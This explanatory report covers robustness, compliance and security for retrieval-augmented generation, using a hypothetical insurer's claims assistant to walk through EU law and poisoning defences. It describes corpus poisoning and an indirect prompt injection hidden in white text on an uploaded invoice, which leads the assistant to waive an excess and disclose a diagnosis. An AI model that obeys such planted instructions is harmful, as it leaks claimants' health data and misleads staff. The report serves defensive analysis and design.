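# Robustness, compliance and security requirements for trustworthy retrieval-augmented generation

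## How retrieval-augmented generation works and what "trustworthy" means for it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages from a collection of documents, called the corpus, when a user asks a question, and a language model uses those passages to answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Without retrieval, a model can draw only on its training data, which excludes a firm's private files and anything newer than the training run, and it tends to invent plausible details to fill gaps. With RAG, an organisation can update its system by changing the corpus, without retraining the model, and answers can include citations to the passages behind them so that readers can check.

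Many organisations use RAG to build assistants that answer questions from their own records. *RAGSmith* (2025), a study of how to combine RAG components, describes company collections as private, quick to change and sometimes self-contradictory, in settings where a wrong answer has serious consequences. The assistant also depends on what is in the corpus, so anyone who can add documents to it can influence the answers.

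### The claims assistant

A hypothetical insurer has built an assistant for its claims department. The corpus contains the 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions of the policy manual, because an old claim falls under the rules in force when the damage happened. It also contains claim files, many with medical reports, and invoices that repair shops and clinics upload through a web portal.

A claims handler uses the assistant to decide on payouts and needs nearly all the information about the claims they are handling. A personnel officer uses it to look up the cover that the insurer gives its own staff and should see no claim files, especially not those of colleagues who are also customers. A contractor hired to assess storm damage should see only the storm claims assigned to that job.

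### From document to answer

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general textbook, divides retrieval-augmented generation into an offline phase, which prepares the documents once, and an online phase, which runs for every question.

Preparation starts with software that extracts clean text from PDFs, web pages and office files and stores it with the source address, page number, section title and timestamp. This metadata is enough to cite a page, but an insurer has to add who approved the document and who may read it.

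The software then splits the text into passages, because the next component accepts only a limited length, typically 512 tokens (words or fragments of words). If a split falls between "water damage is covered" and "unless the pipe was over thirty years old", the search may find only the first half, making the answer wrong even though every document in the corpus is correct.

An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. A vector index stores the passages' embeddings and finds the ones nearest to the question's embedding.

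When the handler types a question, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, give a standard score for the match between a question $x$ and a passage $d$ as a dot product:

$$s(x,d)=\phi_q(x)^\top\phi_d(d)$$

Here $\phi_q$ and $\phi_d$ are the encoders for questions and passages. With toy embeddings of three numbers, a question at (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and a manual passage at (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) score 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.76, while an invoice at (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) scores 0.24. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, called the top-k, and often uses a slower model to re-rank them. Many systems add an older method, keyword search, which scores passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It misses paraphrases but is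 good at finding exact strings such as a claim number. Both kinds of score measure how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether it is true, up to date or something the user is allowed to see.

Next comes prompt assembly. Sunil and colleagues write the probability of an answer $y$ as a weighted sum over the retrieved passages:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{d\in D}P(y\mid x,d)\,P(d\mid x)$$

Under this formula, replacing the text of a passage whose weight stays at 0.2 can shift the probability of any answer by at most 0.2. But the algorithm from Sunil and colleagues, like most working systems, pastes the question and all k passages into a single text. That removes the cap, since one passage can change how the model handles the others. Usually nobody reads the passages before they go in. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the model may treat them, including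 any instructions they contain, as trusted context.

The model then writes the answer, and the system logs it with the question and the passages. At the insurer, this log soon becomes a second store of health data, with its own readers. Engineers like to reuse logged conversations as test cases. The testing platform in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) therefore detects and redacts personal data and secrets before a conversation can enter a test set.

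At the insurer, the following people can reach each step:

| Step | Who can write to it or steer it | Who can read or observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Manual authors, claims staff, any shop or clinic with a portal login | Document administrators |
| Splitting | Engineers; document authors, through layout | Engineers |
| Embedding | Engineers; the embedding model's supplier | Engineers; the supplier, if it hosts the model |
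| Indexing | Index administrators | Anyone with database access |
| Search | Users, through their questions; document authors, through their wording | Engineers; users, through the sources cited |
| Prompt assembly | Engineers, users, and the author of every retrieved passage | Engineers; the language model's supplier, if it hosts the model |
| Answer | Everyone whose text is in the prompt | The user, and anyone to whom the user forwards it |
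| Logging | Users, through their questions | Engineers, testers, auditors |

In *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Nouyep, Salva and Puys (2026) draw two trust boundaries through a RAG pipeline. Outside documents cross the first at ingestion. An attacker may have written them, and they persist in storage. Retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt. Outsiders cannot directly access preprocessing or indexing, but a document accepted earlier can carry an attack into these stages. Of the 38 attacks that Nouyep and colleagues catalogued, 12 belong to document ingestion.

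*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which describe tampering with the knowledge source before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers propose defences that act mainly at that point. These counts reflect what researchers study more than what real attackers do. Still, the invoice portal is where an outsider can leave lasting text in the insurer's system without breaking in.

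### Robustness, compliance and security

Robustness is the ability to keep answering correctly, or to decline properly, when passages are missing, wrong, outdated, contradictory or planted. The claims assistant is not robust if the handler asks for the excess (the part of the damage that the customer pays) on a 2026 water claim and it gives €250 from the 2023 manual instead of the current €500. This failure involves no attacker and no unauthorised access to information.

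Compliance means meeting the duties set by law, regulators and contracts, and being able to show it. Suppose a former customer has a legal right to have a medical report erased. Staff delete the file from the document store but forget the vector index, which still contains its passages. An authorized handler then gets an accurate answer from those passages, but the insurer is still in breach.

Security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data against misuse and attack. In Xu and colleagues' definitions for RAG, an attack on integrity pushes the system to retrieve, produce or act on content the attacker chose. An attack on availability makes it refuse legitimate questions or fail to answer them, and an attack on confidentiality infers or extracts protected knowledge. The claims assistant fails to protect confidentiality if the contractor asks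 which storm claimants have back injuries and it gives names from files outside the assignment.

Xu and colleagues use "protected knowledge" to mean content that may support an answer but that the answer must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy allows. For example, the assistant might be allowed to use a medical report to tell the contractor that a claim file is complete, but still have to keep the diagnosis out of the reply. Controlling what an answer reveals is therefore a separate task from checking who may open a document, though the two are easy to confuse. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a review of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, found that papers using the word "protection" rarely measure the same thing. It separates content disclosure from access control and from pipeline integrity.

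Real failures are messier than these. Suppose a repair shop uploads an invoice with two lines in white type on a white background. The first falsely states that the insurer has waived the excess for this shop's customers. Planting a false document like this is called corpus poisoning. The second is an instruction to the assistant to summarise the claimant's medical history in any letter to the shop. This is an indirect prompt injection, which is text in a retrieved document that the model treats as an instruction. Intake accepts the file, and the passage's embedding is close to those of questions about that repair. Weeks later, the handler asks for a payment letter to the shop, and the top-k passages include text from the invoice and the claimant's medical report. The draft waives the excess and mentions a diagnosis, and the handler skims it and sends it.

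One document has caused a wrong answer, a breach of confidentiality and, almost certainly, a violation of data protection law. A permission check would not have helped, because the handler was entitled to read both documents. The quality team, the security team and the lawyers would all have good reason to treat the incident as their responsibility, and each would probably look for the fault at a different step.

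### Two research definitions

Researchers usually define trustworthiness as a list of dimensions. The two widely cited lists have six each. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy, which it calls the Trust-RAG Compass. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2026) lists reliability, safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and accountability. Its preprint (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives working definitions, which can be used to match dimensions across the two lists.

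| Concern | Zhou and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Factuality | Reliability |
| Steady answers from cluttered or misleading passages | Robustness | Reliability |
| Deliberate manipulation | Robustness | Safety |
| Harmful content reaching vulnerable users | No dimension of its own | Safety |
| Leaks of personal data | Privacy | Privacy |
| Bias | Fairness | Fairness |
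| Seeing how an answer came about | Transparency | Explainability |
| Tracing sources and assigning responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |

Most of the differences are in labels, but the two lists differ in substance on attacks. Zhou and colleagues discuss corpus poisoning and prompt injection under robustness, while Ni and colleagues put adversarial attacks under safety and use reliability for confidence estimates and performance under varied conditions. The planted invoice is therefore a robustness failure on the first list and a safety failure on the second. A buyer who reads that a product scored well on "robustness" has to ask what the testers did. Even the robustness test that Zhou and colleagues built includes no attacks. It compares answers given 3 reference texts with answers given 10, two of them relevant in each case, so it measures tolerance of irrelevant text.

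Neither list has a separate entry for security. This is odd for Ni and colleagues' list, because they trace their dimensions to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, names seven characteristics, including "secure and resilient", which is separate from "safe".

Permissions are the larger omission for an enterprise. Zhou and colleagues test privacy by asking a model for people's email addresses from the archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, and counting the share of requests it refuses. Refusing is always right in that test. In the claims department, however, a system should answer a question about a diagnosis when the handler asks it and refuse when the personnel officer asks the same question. A test that ignores who is asking cannot distinguish a system that enforces these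 permissions from one that refuses everyone. When Xu and colleagues compared earlier surveys, they rated both of these as only partly covering mitigation, recovery or access control.

Both lists also give legal duties little coverage. Ni and colleagues include law and policymaking under accountability, alongside technical means of tracing content such as watermarks, but neither list has a dimension for erasing a record on request or for proving to a supervisor what the system did on a past date. The omission is understandable, because such duties vary by country and industry and a research survey needs categories that apply everywhere, but the insurer must still meet the duties that apply to it. Conversely, both lists include fairness, which is part of robustness, compliance and security mainly where the law forbids discrimination.

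### What firms rank highest

For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) held 13 semi-structured interviews with people who build RAG systems. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between April and June 2025. The researchers recruited firms from their own network and asked each for someone directly involved in implementing RAG. Six of the firms were large, four medium-sized and three small. Most were European, and their fields ranged from hotel software to medicine. The interviewees rated twelve requirements, drawn from the literature, on a scale from 1 to 10.

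Data protection had the highest average rating at 8.9, followed by answer quality at 8.7 and security at 8.5. Ethics and bias came last at 5.6, and some interviewees had not thought about them. With only thirteen raters, the order of the top three means little. Twelve gave quality at least an 8, and the other gave it a 3 because RAG in that firm was a small part of a larger process that could discard bad output. Without that rating, quality would average about 9.2, above data protection. The gap between the top three and ethics is much harder to attribute to the small number of raters.

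The ratings also depended on the setting. One interviewee considered security less pressing for a tool that only employees can reach, and much more pressing once outsiders have access. The claims assistant looks like an internal tool, but by that reasoning its invoice portal makes it an external one.

These systems were mostly at an early stage. Twelve of the thirteen interviewees placed theirs below level 7 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where level 7 means a prototype working in its real setting. Firms may well rank the requirements differently once a system is in daily use. *AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) nevertheless takes ten of the twelve requirements as its starting point, leaving out usability and cost. Neither list has a separate entry for access management, although when Brehme and colleagues asked what had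 been hard, five of the thirteen interviewees mentioned keeping users and projects out of each other's data.

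## What law and public authorities require

Two European laws set most of the duties for an EU insurer that runs a system like the claims assistant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person, and claim files, medical reports and many invoices contain a lot of it. The AI Act grades AI systems by the risk of their intended use and places the heaviest duties on those classed as high-risk. The GDPR continues to apply alongside the AI Act, with narrow exceptions, under the scope clause in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

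Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required insurers and other financial firms to manage and test the risks of their computer systems. None of these laws mentions passages or vector indexes, so an insurer has to turn each duty into a property its staff can check in the pipeline.

### From the GDPR to checkable properties

Purpose limitation means that the insurer may use personal data only for the purposes it stated when it collected them, or for compatible ones. For example, a claimant sends in a medical report so that the insurer can settle a claim. The insurer should check that every document is labelled with its stated purpose and that searches made for other purposes do not return it. When the personnel officer asks about staff cover, no colleague's claim file should reach the prompt, however similar its embedding is to that of the question.

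Data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. In a RAG system, this applies both when staff choose documents for the corpus and when the system adds retrieved passages to the prompt. For example, a letter about a damaged roof does not require the paragraph on the claimant's depression. An auditor can sample prompts and count the passages that contain personal data but were not used in the answer.

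The accuracy principle requires the insurer to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. It covers both the stored files and what the model writes about a claimant, because a draft letter that gives someone the wrong diagnosis is itself inaccurate personal data. To check accuracy, the insurer needs dated documents and test questions with known answers.

People can ask the insurer to give them a copy of their data, correct it and, in many cases, erase it. The insurer normally has one month to respond. One medical report may exist as a PDF, as extracted text, as a dozen passages with embeddings, and in logged prompts and answers, so to meet any of these requests, staff must be able to find every copy from a name or claim number. The insurer may refuse to erase a file that another law requires it to keep, but it then has to know which rule covers which copy.

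The GDPR requires organisations to secure their data processing with measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. These measures should protect confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience, and organisations must test them regularly. An insurer that has never tested its own assistant by attacking it would struggle to show that it complies.

Finally, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing likely to put people at high risk. The GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as one such case, so the claims assistant almost certainly needs an assessment. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. For RAG, that means stating which documents enter the corpus, who can search them and who hosts the models. The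 insurer must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the insurer opens the invoice portal to a thousand more repair shops.

### The German guidance on RAG

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, applied these principles to RAG in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (October 2025), which compares a language model with RAG to one without it, principle by principle. It is guidance rather than law, but a German insurer would have to answer to the authorities that issued it.

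The authorities' base case is a system that one organisation runs entirely on its own machines. All facts come from the documents, and the language model supplies only the wording. They concede that current technology does not always achieve this, since facts from the model's training can slip into answers. If the insurer sends its prompts to a hosted model, the base case no longer applies, and the insurer has to agree with the supplier who is responsible for what.

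Most of RAG's advantages come from keeping personal data in a database instead of in the model. Staff can correct or delete an outdated document, whereas removing one fact from a trained model is largely an unsolved problem. They can also restrict parts of the vector index to certain roles, which is not possible for what a model has learned. For this reason, the authorities accept that a RAG system may process health data and criminal records, provided that the operator meets the other requirements and does not train the model on such data. Logged sources let an auditor trace which passages went into a prompt. Because the model has to store fewer facts, the operator may be able to choose a smaller one and run it in-house, so that no personal data go to an online provider.

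None of this changes the model itself. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, a model that was trained unlawfully remains so inside a RAG system, and the demands for using it lawfully are high. The authorities refer to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, under which a firm that deploys someone else's model should assess whether the developer broke the law in making it. The insurer cannot fix unlawful training by improving its corpus. It needs its supplier to explain how the model was trained, and the same for the embedding model, which may have been trained in a similar way.

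An operator can be transparent about which passages the model received, but can hardly explain how the model got from them to its answer or why a passage has its particular embedding.

RAG creates a new problem for purpose limitation. Suppose the model learned from old news articles that a claimant once went bankrupt. When the claim file is in the prompt, the model may link it to the bankruptcy, and the handler may not notice that part of the answer came from outside the file. The authorities want operators to look for effective measures against such linking at the design stage, but do not name any.

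Their list of tasks for operators is long:

- Have a legal basis for embedding and storing the documents, and check that this still fits the purpose for which the organisation collected them.
- Check regularly that the documents are correct, current and complete.
- Strip out headers, footers and page numbers, split the text where the sense breaks, and remove or anonymise personal data that the system does not need.
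- Choose an embedding model that suits the language of the documents.
- Give employees the right role for their purpose before they search, and plan the separation of data when preparing the documents.
- Keep out documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources, and verify outside databases before connecting them. The authorities expect that a web search will usually fail this check.
- Examine and document whether the language model is suitable.

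The rule on untrustworthy sources is awkward for the insurer, whose invoices come from hundreds of shops that it knows by name but whose files nobody vouches for. The guidance also offers no specific controls against poisoned documents or membership inference (working out from the answers whether someone's record is in the data), though it tells operators to take account of both. When a model relies on its training instead of the documents, the main remedy is a system prompt, a standing instruction to answer only from the sources, but an instruction planted in a passage would compete with it.

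Operators who rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis must weigh that interest against the interests of the people in the data. The authorities let operators count RAG in that balance as lowering the risk, but only for protections beyond those the law already requires. A working delete function would not count in the insurer's favor, because the law requires one anyway.

### Whether the claims assistant is high-risk

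Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The insurer is both, because it built the assistant and uses it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices down to minimal or no risk. Most of a provider's duties depend on whether its system is high-risk.

Annex III of the Act exhaustively lists high-risk uses. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place claims management outside this point, because assessing whether a claim is valid or how much to pay is different from deciding whom to insure and at what price. Car and home insurance are also outside it. On this reading, the claims assistant is not high-risk.

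This reading is open to challenge. The same draft defines risk assessment as evaluating someone's risk profile to decide whether to "offer, deny, revoke or deliver" insurance services, and paying a medical claim is arguably delivering the service. The explicit example should outweigh the loosely worded "deliver", but guidelines do not bind courts and this text is a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor.

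An assistant can also become high-risk through a new use. If an insurer lets underwriters use the assistant's summaries of applicants' old medical claims to set exclusions in new health policies, that is risk assessment. This one purpose is enough to make the assistant high-risk, even if it has many others. Keeping a human in charge does not change whether a use is on the list. It matters only for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work and do not profile people. Dividing the assistant into small modules does not avoid the classification either, because the European Commission judges connected parts as a whole. The insurer should write down an intended purpose that excludes underwriting and set permissions so that underwriters cannot use the tool for it.

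The same software could be classified differently if a public authority used it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's entitlement to public care benefits, even though the handler makes the final decision. A chatbot that only supplies facts such as the applicant's age qualifies for the exemption, as does a tool that summarises medical reports which the handler must then review. The claims assistant interprets the policy manual as well as reporting what is in a file, so the high-risk rules would probably apply to a public body that copied the design.

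### What the AI Act would demand

*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. It treats errors, faults and inconsistencies as robustness issues, and attempts by outsiders to change a system's behaviour as cybersecurity issues. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes a similar split in machine learning research between adversarial causes of changed outputs and natural ones, such as shifts in the data. Under the article, the outdated €250 excess is therefore a robustness failure and the planted invoice is a cybersecurity failure. This division is closer to the list by Ni and colleagues than to that of Zhou and colleagues.

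The wording on attacks, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the training data. Read literally, this does not cover the planted invoice, because a RAG corpus is not training data. But the list is open-ended, and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" fairly describes a false passage once it is in the prompt.

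High-risk systems must also record events automatically. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records are meant to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and to let the provider monitor it after release and the deployer monitor it in operation. A RAG log that holds only questions and answers would serve these purposes poorly. To find out why the assistant waived an excess in March, an investigator would also need the retrieved passages, their versions and the user's role at the time.

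*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that technical logs fall short of Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, careless delegation and oversight that nobody exercised. In the invoice attack, for example, a complete technical log would contain the draft letter and the passages it was based on, but would not show that the handler only skimmed the letter before sending it.

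Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means that the people in charge understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, and can override or stop it. Whatever a system's risk class, the GDPR gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Data protection authorities do not accept a token signature as human involvement, so a handler who approves every draft unread gives the insurer little protection.

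The provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that include its accuracy and known limits. Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk. It requires providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated text in a machine-readable way, with exceptions such as standard editing help. Claims handlers already know that the assistant is an AI system. If the insurer opens the assistant to customers, it must tell them, and its lawyers should settle whether the letters the assistant drafts need marking.

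### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. It bears the date 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

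| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, most prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules in Article 50; enforcement of the rules then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of generated content by certain systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
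| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but were delayed, partly because of a lack of technical standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and published, its system is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A firm building a high-risk RAG system today therefore has no official measure of how robust the system must be.

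According to the European Commission's draft, a high-risk system in the financial sector that is in service before the requirements apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. It is not obvious what counts as a significant design change in a RAG system. A new edition of a policy manual it retrieves from probably does not, but a new language model might well count.

### Validation in drug manufacturing

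Without a standard, a firm has to work out for itself what counts as proof for a system whose answers vary. Drug makers face the same problem because the "good practice" rules known as GxP require them to validate their software, which means showing through documented tests that it does what it should. For ordinary software, testers write down the expected result of each test in advance and compare it with the actual result.

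In Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, an interview from September 2026, the consultant Ulrich Köllisch explains that this does not work for a model that may answer the same question differently each time. But factories already use statistics to validate processes that vary, such as the visual inspection of products for defects, and Köllisch proposes similar methods for RAG.

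At the insurer, that could look like this. Suppose it wants to show with 95% confidence that the assistant gets the excess wrong less than 1% of the time. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent questions would be $0.99^n$. The insurer needs that chance to be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge 299$$

So 299 randomly chosen questions answered without an error would be enough. If the insurer wants to allow one error, it needs 473. The wording of the answers can vary, as long as the tester has fixed in advance that the excess on a 2026 water claim is €500. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones handlers really ask. An attacker does not choose at random and needs only one document that works, so passing the test is evidence of accuracy in normal use but very little evidence of security.

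Köllisch considers all the principles of GAMP 5, the industry's guide to validating computerised systems, applicable to RAG, with more weight on what happens after release. Because documents keep entering the corpus, monitoring and change control have to cover every step from choosing documents to generating answers. Manufacturers also need a register of approved model versions, role-based access, security oversight of every connected data source, and audit records that link each response to its source. For the insurer, this would mean rerunning the excess questions when the 2027 manual arrives, even if the software has not changed. Köllisch advises companies on such matters and was previewing a conference talk, so the claim that existing rules are adequate for RAG is a practitioner's argument and has no regulatory authority.

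### What a legal check leaves open

Security agencies have also started to publish guidance on RAG. The newest example is *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, which ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, published on 17 November 2026. The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems and the risks of outside information sources, including who can access them, how the system selects them and what it does with them. ANSSI warns that attackers have already used some of the published attacks on RAG components. Its recommendations are not law, but the GDPR requires security measures to take the state of the art into account, and a regulator could well consult a national agency's guide to judge what that is.

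Following a security guide does not make a system compliant. ANSSI's 2024 general guide to generative AI does not cover privacy, the protection of personal data or the business performance of the model. A firm could follow the guide fully and still keep a medical report it should have erased, or quote a 2023 manual for a 2026 claim.

Compliance also does not show that a system is robust or secure, although European law requires some of both. The GDPR's accuracy and security duties apply to the claims assistant today, and Article 15 of the AI Act would add to them if the assistant became high-risk. But the GDPR's accuracy duty covers only personal data. If a handler asks in general terms about the excess for water damage and gets the outdated 2023 figure, the answer is wrong, but the duty does not apply because the answer contains no personal data.

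The security duty requires organisations to take appropriate measures, but these can still fail. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, that a successful intrusion does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The court also ruled that the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. An insurer can therefore have complied despite a leak, and may be unable to prove compliance even if it has never had one.

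Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes yes-or-no items such as whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are on record and whether robustness test reports exist. A yes shows that someone ran a test, but not that the test was hard. Where possible, the table below therefore lists evidence that a second person could reproduce. Duties marked "High-risk only" would apply to the claims assistant only if it were reclassified as high-risk, and no earlier than 2 December 2027.

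| Duty | Binds the claims assistant? | Pipeline step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation (GDPR) | Yes | Intake, search | A stated purpose for each document; test searches in each role that return nothing outside that role's purpose |
| Minimisation (GDPR) | Yes | Intake, splitting, prompt assembly | A sample of prompts, with a count of personal data that the answers did not need |
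| Accuracy (GDPR) | Yes, for personal data | Intake, search, answer | Edition and review date of each document; error rate on questions with known answers |
| Access (GDPR) | Yes | Indexing, logging | A trial request for an invented claimant that finds every planted copy |
| Correction (GDPR) | Yes | Intake, indexing, answer | The same question before and after a correction |
| Erasure (GDPR) | Yes, with exceptions | Intake, indexing, logging | A search of every store after a deletion; the legal ground for anything kept |
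| Security of processing (GDPR) | Yes | All steps | Results of permission tests and trial attacks, with dates and fixes |
| Impact assessment (GDPR) | Almost certainly | Before intake; again when risks change | A dated assessment that matches the current sources, users and models |
| Lawfulness of the models (GDPR) | Yes | Embedding, answer | The insurer's assessment of how each supplier trained its model |
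| Telling people that they are using AI, and marking generated text (AI Act, Article 50) | Partly, depending on use | Answer | The notice as customers see it; a check that software can detect the marking |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (AI Act, Article 15) | High-risk only | All steps | Declared error rates; tests with poor documents; tests with planted ones |
| Logging (AI Act, Article 12) | High-risk only | Logging | A past answer that an auditor can reconstruct, down to the passage versions |
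| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | High-risk only | Answer | Records of drafts that handlers changed or rejected; trial drafts with deliberate errors |
| Instructions for deployers (AI Act, Article 13) | High-risk only | Answer | Instructions that state the intended purpose, measured accuracy and known limits |

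## Admitting documents and limiting the harm of false ones

An insurer can label every document and log every prompt and still send out a wrong answer because someone has planted a false document in its corpus. Corpus poisoning works only if the search retrieves the planted passage and the model repeats its claim instead of the true one. The repair shop's invoice from the first section easily meets the first condition, and it does harm if the model repeats the invoice's claim about the excess instead of the policy manual's.

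*Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences (Tran, Dang et al., 2026), distinguishes attackers who want a particular wrong answer to a chosen question from those who want bad answers to many questions. Most tests cover attacks on chosen questions.

### The standard test

Much of this research builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Wei Zou and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They took 100 questions from each of several public collections and chose a plausible wrong answer to each question, such as 5,000 square feet instead of 4,700 for the area of a basketball court. A language model then wrote five short passages supporting each wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 97% on Natural Questions,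 a set of search queries with answers in Wikipedia.

That set-up favors the attacker because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so the planted ones could fill the whole prompt. Mohanty and colleagues reused the documents with a different search model and different language models, and 79% of the attacks succeeded.

In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG succeeded 5% to 30% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, when only one of ten retrieved passages was planted. But CorruptRAG, a later attack designed to work with a single document, reportedly succeeded 86% to 98% of the time. An attack success rate therefore means little without the type of attack and the numbers of planted and retrieved passages.

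### Screening at intake

If the insurer rejects a false document at intake, the system cannot retrieve it later. But software is bad at recognising false documents from their text. Mohanty and colleagues rebuilt two simple checks from the PoisonedRAG experiments, one for unnatural wording and one for duplicates. Together, the checks lowered attack success only from 79% to 77%. In the original experiments, the wording check was worse than guessing at telling planted passages from genuine ones. Word statistics do not measure whether a passage is true, and a planted passage can be ordinary, well-formed text that is wrong only in what it claims.

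It is easier to check where a document came from. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) used a manifest, a list of approved files with the source and hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest.

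Hashes also detect tampering that embeddings miss. Mohanty and colleagues describe a study of insiders who change one number in a genuine document, for example by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The embeddings before and after the change had a similarity above 0.999, where 1 is the maximum, but the hash would change completely. An insider who can also edit the manifest could register the new hash, so a second person should have to approve each entry.

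This is easy to organise for the policy manual. An author submits an edition, a colleague approves it, and the software records the hash, the date and both names. Invoices are harder because nobody vouches for their contents, but the insurer needs them to pay claims.

It can, however, limit what an invoice counts as evidence of. An invoice is good evidence of what the shop charged but no evidence of what the policy covers, so the search should leave invoices out when a handler asks about policy terms. Intake software can also compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page, which would expose the two white lines in the planted invoice. These checks should run before indexing so that they also cover any summaries the software derives from a document.

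### Ranking passages by source trust

When doubtful documents have to stay in the corpus, the system can still rank them lower. TriShieldRAG, the defence that Mohanty and colleagues built, gives each retrieved passage $d$ a trust score:

$$\text{trust}(d)=0.45\,\text{prov}(d)+0.35\,c(d)+0.20\,\text{rel}(d)$$

Here $\text{prov}$ is a rating of the source from 0 to 1, $c$ is the share of the passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages, and $\text{rel}$ is the relevance score from the search. Relevance has the lowest weight because the attacker can influence it most directly. The system drops passages that score below 0.35.

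Suppose an invoice comes from a source with a neutral rating of 0.5, shares 60% of its words with the other passages and has a relevance of 0.9. Its trust score is 0.225 + 0.21 + 0.18 = 0.615, so it stays. If the insurer lowered the source's rating to 0.1, the invoice would score 0.435 and still stay. In a weighted sum, relevance and shared wording can make up for a bad source. A rule that excludes unapproved sources outright avoids this problem.

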